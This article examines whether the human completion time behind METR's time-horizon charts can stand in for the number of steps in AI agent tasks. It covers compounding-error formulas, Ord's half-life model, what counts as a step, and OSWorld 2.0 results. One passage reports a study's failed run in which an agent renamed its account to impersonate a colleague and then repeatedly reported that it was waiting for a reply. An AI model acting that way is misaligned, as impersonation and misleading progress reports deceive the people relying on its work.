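# Human completion time as a proxy for the number of steps in an agent task

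## What is human completion time, and how is it measured for agent tasks?

Human completion time is the time a skilled person needs to finish a task. Researchers use it to measure the length of the tasks they use to test AI agents, which are AI models with software that lets them use tools and work without human help. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit research organisation. In March 2025, METR began charting the length of the software tasks each leading model could finish, measured by how long they take humans. People now often cite the chart when they argue about how fast AI is advancing.

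*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes a small repair to METR's own code, one of the tasks METR timed. A data-analysis program had crashed with a "file not found" error when it should have saved a chart. An outside contractor fixed the problem in 81 minutes, while a METR engineer who already knew the code took 5. An agent running OpenAI's o1 attempted the same repair six times. The engineers who maintain the code graded each attempt as they would a colleague's work, from 0 for a fix on the wrong lines to 1 for a fix they could accept unchanged. The o1 agent averaged 0.875, and agents running GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.35 and 0.45. Measured by the contractor's time, this is an 81-minute task, regardless of how long the agent took.

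### Why minutes

Scores on ordinary AI benchmarks are hard to compare because they have no common unit, so 60% on one test doesn't mean the same thing as 60% on another. Kwa and colleagues also argue that benchmark tasks are often artificial, that designers often choose them because current models fail at them, and that models reach the maximum score on each new benchmark faster than on the last. No single test suits both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little useful work, and the models of six years later.

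Human completion time puts very different tasks on one scale. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about 3 seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes 1 minute, and finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Working out how one data format maps onto another and writing a script to do the conversion takes 56 minutes. Writing custom graphics-card code to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours.

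METR's statistics come from item response theory, which psychometricians use to estimate both how able each candidate is and how hard each question is from a table of right and wrong answers. Difficulty in that framework has no natural unit. METR took its difficulty ratings from outside the table, using the number of minutes each task takes a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call this anchoring the key idea of METR's chart. They contrast it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no such anchor and can pool many benchmarks, but whose values are harder to interpret. METR's approach requires finding out how long each task takes a person.

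### Timing the baseliners

METR times people, whom it calls baseliners, as they attempt the tasks for pay. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, but they lack the background knowledge an employee would have. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and it pays bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. It uses a scoring program to determine whether each attempt succeeded. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the completion times of its successful attempts (the *n*th root of the product of *n* completion times).

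That is the procedure for most of the longer tasks, which come from a suite called HCAST. The original study used 97 HCAST tasks, running from 1 minute to 30 hours. METR handled two other groups differently. For 66 very short tasks, such as the choice of file name above, it timed its own employees on a purpose-built web page, because the usual set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds of overhead. The other group was RE-Bench, seven research problems in machine learning. Baseliners had a fixed 8 hours to score as high as they could, so METR entered 8 hours as the human time. It used the average score of people who had worked for 7 to 9 hours as the threshold for an agent to pass.

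The study drew on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all, but 21 of its 169 rated tasks had no usable human time. METR's researchers estimated those times from how long similar tasks had taken, or from how long colleagues had needed when checking that the task worked. The share of estimated times has grown since. The enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks with typically about four human attempts each, and Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate because METR could not get valid timings. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long tasks more often have guessed times, and the long tasks are the ones that separate today's strongest agents from each other.

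### From success rates to a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which it is predicted to succeed on a given share of tasks, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian define this formally, with *p*(*t*) as the probability that the agent succeeds at a random task with human completion time *t*. If *p*(*t*) strictly decreases as *t* grows, the horizon at success rate *q* is the one value of *t* for which *p*(*t*) = *q*. The horizon depends on the population of tasks, so a horizon measured on software tasks may not hold for other kinds of work.

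To estimate the curve, METR runs the agent about six times on every task, marks each run as a success or a failure, and fits a logistic regression:

logit *p* = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

The left side, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. Each agent has its own fitted *a* and *b*, and its log-odds drop by *b* each time human time doubles. At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). At 80% the odds are four to one and the log-odds are about 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((*a* − 1.386)/*b*).

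OpenAI's GPT-5 gives a worked case. Its 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running page of results. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays METR's 80% figure of 25 minutes. With *t* in minutes, those two points imply *b* ≈ 0.565 and *a* ≈ 4.01, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Human time of task | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
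|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

A horizon of about two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% is an average across tasks, and success rates on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

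The curve also has only two adjustable numbers, which limits what it can show about reliability. One of the paper's main authors points out in a later note for METR that the 80% horizon is therefore not a fully independent estimate. If an agent improves on very hard tasks, its curve can flatten, lowering its 80% horizon. Extended to 99%, the GPT-5 curve above would give a horizon of about half a minute, which should not be trusted. According to the note, measuring a 99% horizon would require roughly 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, while METR's whole suite has 228 tasks.

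### Conventions that move the figure

Suppose two baseliners finish a task, one in 30 minutes and one in 2 hours, and a third gives up after 3 hours. METR's rule gives a human time of 60 minutes, the geometric mean of the two successful times. Two other summaries are also defensible. The arithmetic mean of the successful times is 75 minutes, and the geometric mean of all three times is about 87 minutes, counting 3 hours as the least time the third person would have needed.

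Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because human times are roughly log-normal (a few people take much longer than the rest) and because the geometric mean predicts agents' success better. In the later note, METR estimates that arithmetic means would raise the average times across the suite by about 25%.

Leaving out failures is the more contestable choice. METR's defence is that many baseliners failed for reasons that do not apply to an agent. Some lacked the expertise, some seem to have been bored or interrupted, and the pay scheme gave people a reason to guess quickly or quit early and move on to a task with better expected earnings. An odd result gives this some support. When METR fitted its curve to the baseliners, who could spend up to 8 paid hours on a task, their 50% horizon was around 1.5 hours. But some failures surely do reflect difficulty, and dropping those makes a task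 look shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for failed attempts and found that agents' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

Human completion times also depend on who is timed. METR hires competent professionals. Engineers at a leading AI company would be faster, so timing them instead would shorten every human time and therefore every horizon. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in the course of a normal job. This bias is in the opposite direction from the one caused by discarding failed attempts, but no one has shown that the two cancel.

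Little of this matters for METR's main purpose, which is to measure how fast agents' horizons grow. If every human time is too short by the same proportion, every agent's horizon is too short by that proportion, and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but did not test for one possible bias, that METR may have put stronger baseliners on harder tasks. Errors in the human times do matter to anyone who wants to know how much work a two-hour task contains, because the answer depends on the human time itself.

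### Where measurement stands

The tasks behind the first time horizons mostly took contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, and agents have since become too capable for those tasks to measure well. When an agent passes nearly everything in the suite, its curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, and small differences in which long tasks were chosen can shift that point a lot. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, Cotra gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

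On 20 November 2026, METR published an update to its task set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. The scale now extends well past 16 hours, but at the upper end "human completion time" tends to mean an informed opinion about how long somebody would take. This is understandable, because measuring these times would mean paying several professionals for a week each on every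 task, and most of them might fail. As a result, the horizons quoted for the newest models rest on much less timing of people than the early ones did.

Human completion time is a number of minutes, whether it is timed or guessed. Many arguments about what agents will be able to do depend instead on the number of steps in a task, where a step is a point at which an unrepaired error makes the whole task fail. An agent with a small chance of such an error at each step will fail more often on tasks with more steps. It is an open question whether, and when, human minutes can stand in for the number of steps. The charting bug took one person 5 minutes and another 81, and METR's record of it has no step count for either of them.

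## How do arguments about compounding errors turn minutes into steps?

Arguments about compounding errors begin with a number of steps. Suppose that a task has *N* steps, and that at each one an agent has the same probability *e* of making an error it never repairs, regardless of how the earlier steps went. The agent gets through the first step with probability 1 − *e* and through the first two with probability (1 − *e*)². Its chance of finishing the whole task is

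success = (1 − *e*)^*N*

An agent with a 1% chance of error at each step finishes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and less than 1% of 500-step tasks. People often cite this decline as a reason to doubt that language models can do long tasks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (an autoregressive model writes one piece of text at a time, each based on the text before it).

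Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to reach a more optimistic conclusion. They ask how many steps a task can have if the agent is to succeed at a chosen rate *s*. Setting (1 − *e*)^*N* equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives

*N* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 − *e*)

When the per-step error rate *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so the longest task an agent has a 50% chance of completing has about 0.693/*e* steps. Halving *e* doubles that number of steps.

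| Success per step | Per-step error | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 5% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 | 223 |

On a test of single steps, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny, but it allows tasks ten times as long. This is why Sinha and colleagues think short benchmarks can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

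None of this involves time. The table applies to any task whose steps someone can count, but METR's chart measures tasks in human minutes.

### A half-life in human minutes

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of the compounding model that works in minutes from the start. In Ord's model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human time. This is a constant hazard rate, the same pattern as radioactive decay, and it gives each agent a half-life *h*:

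success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the task's human time, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. If *h* is 60 minutes, the agent succeeds on half of 1-hour tasks, a quarter of 2-hour tasks and 6% of 4-hour tasks. Doubling the human time squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

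The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The horizon at success rate *p* is the half-life multiplied by ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). This multiplier is 0.32 at 80%, about 1/7 at 90%, about 1/70 at 99% and about 1/700 at 99.9%. So an agent with a half-life of an hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take people up to 52 seconds.

Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six agents and judged that they matched the data about as well as METR's own curves, using one adjustable number per agent instead of METR's two. The fit varied by agent, and Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's best agent at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. An exponential curve predicts 0.32. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, cites later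 METR figures of about 55 and 20 minutes for the same agent, which make the ratio 0.36. Because the estimates are so uncertain, one agent's ratio is weak evidence for or against the exponential model. GPT-5's ratio, 0.18, is further from the prediction. Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the hazard rate probably isn't constant.

The 2025 model's predictions do not depend on how a task is divided. Ord gives the example of a 60-minute task that could also be treated as six 10-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task plus forty 1-minute tasks. If the agent's half-life is 60 minutes, it has an 89.1% chance of completing each 10-minute piece, and 0.891 to the sixth power is 0.5, the same as its chance of completing the undivided task. Ord suggests that the hazard might be constant because a longer task has more steps at which the attempt can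 end, but the model's predictions require only minutes, not a count of steps.

Ord adds in the essay's web version that dividing the hazard rate by some factor at every point in a task multiplies the horizons at all success rates by that factor, even if the hazard rate varies during the task. If the 50% and 80% horizons both double every seven months, as METR's first data suggested, then the hazard per human minute halves every seven months, but we can't yet infer anything about the error per step.

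### Where the minutes become steps

To get from human time to steps, one more quantity is needed, the number of steps an agent faces per minute of human time. If this step density is *d*, then

*N* = *d* × *t*

and the compounding formula becomes success = (1 − *e*)^(*d* × *t*). For small *e*, the half-life is about 0.693/(*d* × *e*). An agent's success curve therefore gives the product of step density and per-step error, but neither of them separately.

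An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes could have any of the per-step errors below. All three rows predict the same success rate at every human time, so more data on success and human time would not help distinguish them. The last column gives the chance of success on a different task known to have exactly 100 steps.

| Step density | Steps in an hour-long task | Success per step | Per-step error | Success on a 100-step task |
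|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 10 minutes | 6 | 89.09% | 10.91% | 1 in 100,000 |
| One a minute | 60 | 98.85% | 1.15% | 31% |
| Ten a minute | 600 | 99.88% | 0.12% | 89% |

The assumed number of steps per minute can therefore decide whether the 100-step task looks hopeless or easy. That number also depends on whose time is used. Suppose the charting bug that METR timed took 20 steps to repair. That is four steps per minute using the time of the engineer who knew the code, but about one step every four minutes using the contractor's time.

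Many arguments leave out the density of steps, which amounts to assuming one step per unstated unit of time. Sinha and colleagues derive a formula for task length measured in steps, then apply it to METR's horizon, which is measured in human time, to work out the success per step an agent would need for its horizon to keep doubling. Starting from a horizon of one step, the required values are 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. If the first horizon had contained ten steps, the series would have started at 93%, 97% and 98%. In both series, shrinking gains in success per step keep doubling the horizon, so the paper's main point holds, but the individual percentages depend on how time is converted to steps.

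The missing conversion from minutes to steps matters more in an argument that Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) make in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They introduce the time horizon as a measure of how long tasks take people, then explain its growth by supposing that a task of length *n* needs *n* independent steps. That makes the horizon inversely proportional to the per-step error. Since error typically falls as a power law in training compute, which has grown exponentially, they infer that the horizon grows exponentially too. This inference holds only if the number of steps per minute of human time is the same for short and long tasks, and for older and newer agents. If a newer agent does the same work in half as many steps, its half-life doubles with no change in its per-step error.

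It is also easy to switch from time to steps when retelling Ord. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a forum post that roughly calculates whether agents can cover their costs, correctly describes Ord's half-life in hours but then explains the decline by "a constant per-step failure probability". That is one possible reason for a constant hazard per minute, but the half-life alone doesn't give the per-step probability.

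Some papers distinguish human time from steps. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming problems, calls exponential decay in human time "Hypothesis P" and treats it as a coarse version of the idea that each added skill multiplies the chance of success by another factor. *The Ineliminable Anchor* allows that horizons can help estimate a per-step probability once they have been calibrated to the decisions in a specific task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran experiments on tasks with a known number of steps and notes that applying the results to METR's data would need a "bridge" from steps to rated human time.

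Some purposes don't require converting minutes to steps. Someone who has measured an agent's half-life on software tasks can work entirely in minutes to predict its success on similar tasks with known human times. Ord's ratios don't require the conversion either, because the number of steps per minute cancels. Problems arise when someone uses a per-step error rate to predict a horizon in hours, or uses a horizon in hours to infer how reliable the agent is at each step.

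### Time as a count of requirements

Sourbut (2026) explicitly argues in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* that human time is a noisy estimate of the "number of somewhat challenging requirements necessary to complete the task". Each requirement is something a person has to know or work out, and then carry out, which adds some time. Requirements vary in length, so a task with a few slow ones can take longer than a task with many quick ones, but longer tasks have more requirements on average.

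Sourbut treats a task's requirements as a more or less random draw from a large pool of possible ones. If an agent cannot meet a fraction *e* of the pool, the chance that it can meet all *N* requirements of a task is (1 − *e*)^*N*, the same formula as before. Sourbut's example is an agent that can meet 98% of requirements. It has a 50% chance of completing a task with about 34 requirements and a 36% chance of completing one with 50.

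Sourbut uses the same formula but gives *e* a different meaning. In the usual version, the agent can do every step but eventually slips on one. In Sourbut's version, the agent mostly fails because a task includes something it can't do, although it meets some requirements only on some attempts. Averaged over many tasks, slips and missing abilities produce identical curves, but they differ when the agent tries the same task again. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time overall on a set of tasks. A second attempt at each task raises the chance of at least one success to 75% if all failures are independent slips, but leaves it at 50% if they all come from missing abilities.

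In METR's results, GPT-5 always passed or always failed many tasks of similar length, which is hard to explain if every task carries the same risk of a slip. Its mixed results on the other tasks show that chance also matters.

Sourbut accepts that the division into requirements is partly subjective, since anyone can split them into smaller, quicker and more numerous pieces. Splitting them doesn't harm the fitted curve, for the reason Ord gave, but the 98% has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as one requirement. Sourbut also mentions ways human time could be a biased count. A long task may be easier than its length suggests if it repeats similar work or offers several routes to the goal, and harder if it needs more planning and coordination.

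### Four assumptions

Reading a per-step error off a success curve in human minutes, with the simple compounding formula, takes four assumptions:

1. The number of steps is proportional to human time, with the same step density in short and long tasks.
2. Every step carries the same risk.
3. Steps are independent, so getting through the earlier ones does not change the risk at the next.
4. The agent does not repair its errors.

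The assumption that steps are proportional to human time matters most when someone extends the curve to longer tasks. With a half-life of 60 minutes, an agent should finish an 8-hour task about 0.4% of the time if the task has eight times as many steps as a 1-hour task, but about 6% of the time if it has only four times as many. The 0.4% estimate could also be too high because, as Zhao points out, a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than its human time.

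Risk can vary a great deal from step to step, and average success will still fall roughly exponentially, so long as short and long tasks draw their steps from the same mix. Ord suggested a model with varying risks in a reply to *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post with a rival explanation in which the hardest part of a task decides whether the agent fails. Ord also called the constant hazard rate a first-order approximation and expected something better to replace it. It is a more serious problem if whole tasks differ in risk per minute. Ord notes in the 2025 essay that averaging over such tasks makes success fall more slowly than an exponential, even if the hazard is constant within each one.

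The steps of a task are not independent when the work repeats. If a task is to convert 100 files in the same format, an agent that converts the first correctly will probably convert the rest, so the 100 conversions carry little more risk than one. Errors can also become more likely as a task goes on, for example if an early choice makes later work harder. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that allows for both. It multiplies the chances of success at each step, given success at all the earlier ones, and lets the accumulated risk grow as a power of the task's length. With a power of 1, risk compounds steadily, as in the simple formula, while a lower power makes it build up more slowly as tasks get longer.

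The assumption about repair causes confusion because *e* can stand for two error rates. Sinha and colleagues assume, for their derivation only, that any single error ruins the task. METR scores the finished work, so an agent that makes a mistake and fixes it can still pass. A per-step error rate inferred from METR's data therefore counts only the errors the agent doesn't fix.

Ord takes the good fit of the exponential curve as indirect evidence that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. This evidence is weak, because an agent that promptly fixes a constant share of its errors would also have an exponential curve, with a lower but constant hazard rate. Ord's comparison with people is more suggestive. METR's baseliners had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may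 be better at repairing their errors, although Ord notes that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

An agent that corrects its own errors can complete much longer tasks. If it initially gets 10% of steps wrong but finds and fixes nine in ten of those errors, its final error rate is 1% per step, and it can complete 69-step tasks about half the time. Someone who measured only its first attempts at each step would predict a 50% success rate at about 7 steps.

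## What counts as a step, and do longer tasks contain proportionally more of them?

A per-step error rate means little unless "step" is defined. David Rein, who helped write METR's original paper, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026) that one intuition behind using human time is the number of actions a task requires, but he called that number "problematic and mushy". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, defines a task's length as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions with the environment that it requires. The counts of decisions, actions and interactions can differ widely for the same task.

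### Candidates for a step

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026), a study of failed runs, describes an agent working in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. Instead, it renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

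The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only two of them, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything in the outside world. Whether the run counts as long or very short therefore depends on whether steps are actions or external changes. Neither count gives the number of points at which an unrepaired error would make the task fail. The 81 turns of waiting added few new ways to go wrong because the run was already failing, although each was a chance to notice the mistake and fix it.

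External changes are worth counting because they are often the hardest things to undo. But an agent can misread a document and report the wrong answer without changing anything outside itself. A task can also fail because the agent doesn't make a necessary change, as this one did when the agent didn't copy the code.

Actions, tool calls and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) are easier to count because software logs them. Their number depends heavily on how the agent is set up. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a June 2026 benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. The lab tested some models both with one tool call per turn and with several. These are averages per task:

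| Agent | Turns | Tool calls | Tokens written | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, one call per turn | 190.5 | 190.5 | 259,500 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several calls per turn | 103 | 481.8 | 224,000 | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, several calls per turn | 95.2 | 149.8 | 37,100 | 13.0% |

Letting Opus 4.8 make several tool calls per turn nearly halved its turns and multiplied its tool calls by 2.5, on the same tasks and with similar success. The number of steps also depends on the software around the model. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair code, usually took two to three times as many actions as OpenHands, another such program, on the same benchmarks.

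Subtasks are closer to how people describe their work, but their number depends on how finely someone divides the work. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) analyses computer use at levels from single operations to goals. A person and an agent can follow similar high-level steps but use quite different clicks.

*OSWorld 2.0* gives each task an average of about 27 checkpoints, which could count as steps. An agent completes a task only if the final result passes all of its checkpoints, but the results do not fit the simple compounding formula. Opus 4.8 at its best earned 54.8% of the partial credit. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with that probability, it would have completed fewer than one task in ten million, yet it completed a fifth of the tasks. Its failures must cluster, either because one mistake causes several checkpoints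 to fail or because some tasks are much easier than others.

The compounding formula requires a count of the decisions where an error would go unrepaired and ruin the task. These decisions are hard to identify even with hindsight. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a Claude model read 95 failed runs and mark where the fatal error entered. In 88 of those runs, people had already marked a "decisive" step, whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude's mark came earlier in 37 of the 88. The two marks identify different things, since an error can enter at one point and remain fixable until a later one. Successful runs are even less informative, because their logs do not show which of the agent's correct decisions would have ruined the task if the agent had made them wrongly.

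### Required and realised length

Chen and colleagues treat length as a property of the task that doesn't depend on who attempts it, whereas a log records what one agent did. Wang, Wen and colleagues call the task's own length the required horizon and the length of an agent's attempt the realised horizon. They point out that repeated failures can mean an agent takes eighty operations to do a task that requires twenty.

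A raw action count is a poor basis for a per-step error rate because it includes wasted actions. Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks that require twenty operations, and typically takes eighty actions on each. Dividing the risk over twenty steps gives an error rate of 3.4% per step. Dividing it over eighty gives 0.9%, which makes the agent look four times as reliable per step. A more competent agent that had the same success rate but took only the necessary actions would look worse.

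*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by defining a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, from the first search to the checkout. A simple task still has a short horizon when an agent takes 50 actions on it because it keeps failing at one part.

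Agents often take far more steps than the minimum. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) compared agents' runs with routes that people had worked out for the same computer tasks. It found that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many actions as necessary. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), a test on office software, people needed 5.6 actions on simple tasks and 41.4 on complex ones. Agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many on the simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on the complex ones. The excess varies by agent and task, so dividing every count by the same number would not remove it.

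Extra actions also aren't always mistakes. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but agents fail more often on hard tasks, which need more work. Among agents attempting the same task, successful runs were longer than failed ones on 263 of 416 tasks.

Agents can take nearly the same number of actions on a task while doing very different work. In one pair of runs on a one-line repair, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and one using GPT-4 took 36. The Claude agent read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and spent several actions checking it. The GPT-4 agent repeatedly edited the file, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

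An advantage of human time is that it does not depend on the agent. It includes some time wasted on people's mistakes, but that waste is the same for every agent being compared. The minimum number of actions would avoid this waste, but counting it requires knowing the best route. For a research problem, nobody may know that route, and an ideal agent that already had the answer would skip most of the work of finding it.

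### Human time and agents' actions in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* lets us check directly whether tasks that take people longer also take agents more actions. Two annotators independently timed each task, and each gave a range, such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours". The researchers took the midpoint of each range, then the geometric mean of the two midpoints, so a task that both annotators rated "2–5 hours" counts as 3.5 hours. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

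Tasks of under 30 minutes counted as easy for people, those of 30 minutes to 2 hours as medium, and longer ones as hard. Agents used more actions on the longer tasks. The share using at most 150 actions on average fell from 20.8% for easy tasks to zero for hard ones, while the share using 301 to 450 rose from 18.9% to 42.9%.

This does not establish that actions rise in proportion to time, because every run had to stop at 500 actions. A human-hard task takes at least four times as long as a human-easy one, and nearly 80% of the human-easy group already used more than 150 actions. Four times that would be over 600, so a proportional rise could not have shown up within the limit.

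In the original OSWorld, the median task takes a person about two minutes, and agents average roughly 30 actions per task. On the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions, making one call per turn. The median human time is 48 times as long, but the action count is only about 11 times as high, so the rate falls from around 15 actions per human minute to 3. The comparison is rough because it uses average action counts but median times, the agents differ, and one terminal command can replace dozens of clicks. Still, at the original tasks' rate, the new tasks would have averaged over 1,400 actions.

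Agents' success followed human time less closely than their effort did. The researchers called a task hard for agents if five models' average partial-credit score was below 0.3, and easy if it was above 0.7. Agents found 76.3% of human-hard tasks hard, along with 57.4% of human-medium tasks and 44.4% of human-easy ones. Only 11.1% of the human-easy tasks were easy for agents.

Those percentages fit groups of 38, 61 and 9 tasks, so the surprising 44.4% is probably four tasks out of nine. (The action shares do not fit a group of nine, and may count individual runs.) The researchers' explanation is still plausible. One booking task has a pop-up that drifts across the screen. A person easily closes it in one quick step, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots is very likely to fail at that step because it clicks where the pop-up used to be.

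Full completion, which requires passing every checkpoint, shows a clearer decline:

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Each band has about 20 tasks, so one more completion raises its completion rate by about five percentage points, and the sudden drop after 137 minutes could be partly luck. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that are long because they are repetitive or combine unrelated subtasks, and both kinds are common in ordinary work.

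### Work in which time and steps diverge

Repetition adds human time faster than it adds steps if one solution works for every case, as with the 100 file conversions, but not if each case needs fresh attention. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a simulated vending business in which agents make simple decisions over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model tested had runs that went off course because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops, and each new order was another chance to make a mistake.

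Waiting adds time but hardly any steps. A person who starts a long computation and comes back an hour later has made one or two decisions. In METR's machine-learning research problems, where baseliners had a fixed 8 hours, the recorded human time would have been 8 hours regardless of how many decisions the work involved. Waiting can also inflate action counts, and it made up 13.9% of agents' actions in *OSWorld 2.0*.

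Some tasks depend almost entirely on one hard insight. Rein's example in the AXRP interview is a METR task built on a modified version of MD5, an old function that turns any file into a short code. The task is to find two inputs that produce the same code. The solver has to know which published attacks might work and adapt one. Rein described the task as more "expertise-heavy" than "serial action-heavy". It takes a person a long time, but it does not contain a long series of separate hurdles.

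A task with a short time estimate and few edits can also depend on an insight that agents miss. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 code repairs of two to eight lines that none of the 19 agents managed, although human annotators had expected each to take under an hour. In one, a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib doubled in resolution every time a program saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The fix is three lines long, and the annotators estimated that it would take under 15 minutes. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten, but it misunderstood how the surrounding code worked.

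Alternative routes reduce the effective number of steps, because an agent that fails on one route can still finish by another. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes a ten-step task 60% of the time. If there is a second, independent route of the same length, and the agent can tell when the first has failed, it finishes 84% of the time, as though the task had between three and four steps. A person who succeeds on the first route takes the same time whether or not the second exists. One *OSWorld 2.0* task can be solved either by clicking through the application or by editing its stored data directly. Others require an exact final format, and shortcuts that skip the final check tend to fail on them.

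Coordination works in the other direction. Wang, Bai and colleagues build long tasks by joining short ones, and write the minimum number of actions for *s* subtasks as

*H* = *H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₛ + *ε*(*s*)

where each *H* on the right is the length of one subtask and *ε*(*s*) is the extra work of managing them together. A robot that has stacked some cubes must check that they are still standing before it moves on to the spheres. How fast *ε* grows depends on the work. If every pair of subtasks needed one check, four subtasks would need 6 checks and eight would need 28. People spend time on coordination too, so human time captures some of it, but a glance that takes a person a second can be a separate action for an agent, and a separate chance to forget.

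In tests of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both 2025 models, success rates held steady or fell slowly over the first few added subtasks, then dropped sharply. Either growing coordination demands or failing memory could cause this pattern. The drop came after very few subtasks in web tasks but later in database tasks, so the number of subtasks doesn't measure difficulty consistently across domains either.

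### METR's rule on divisible work

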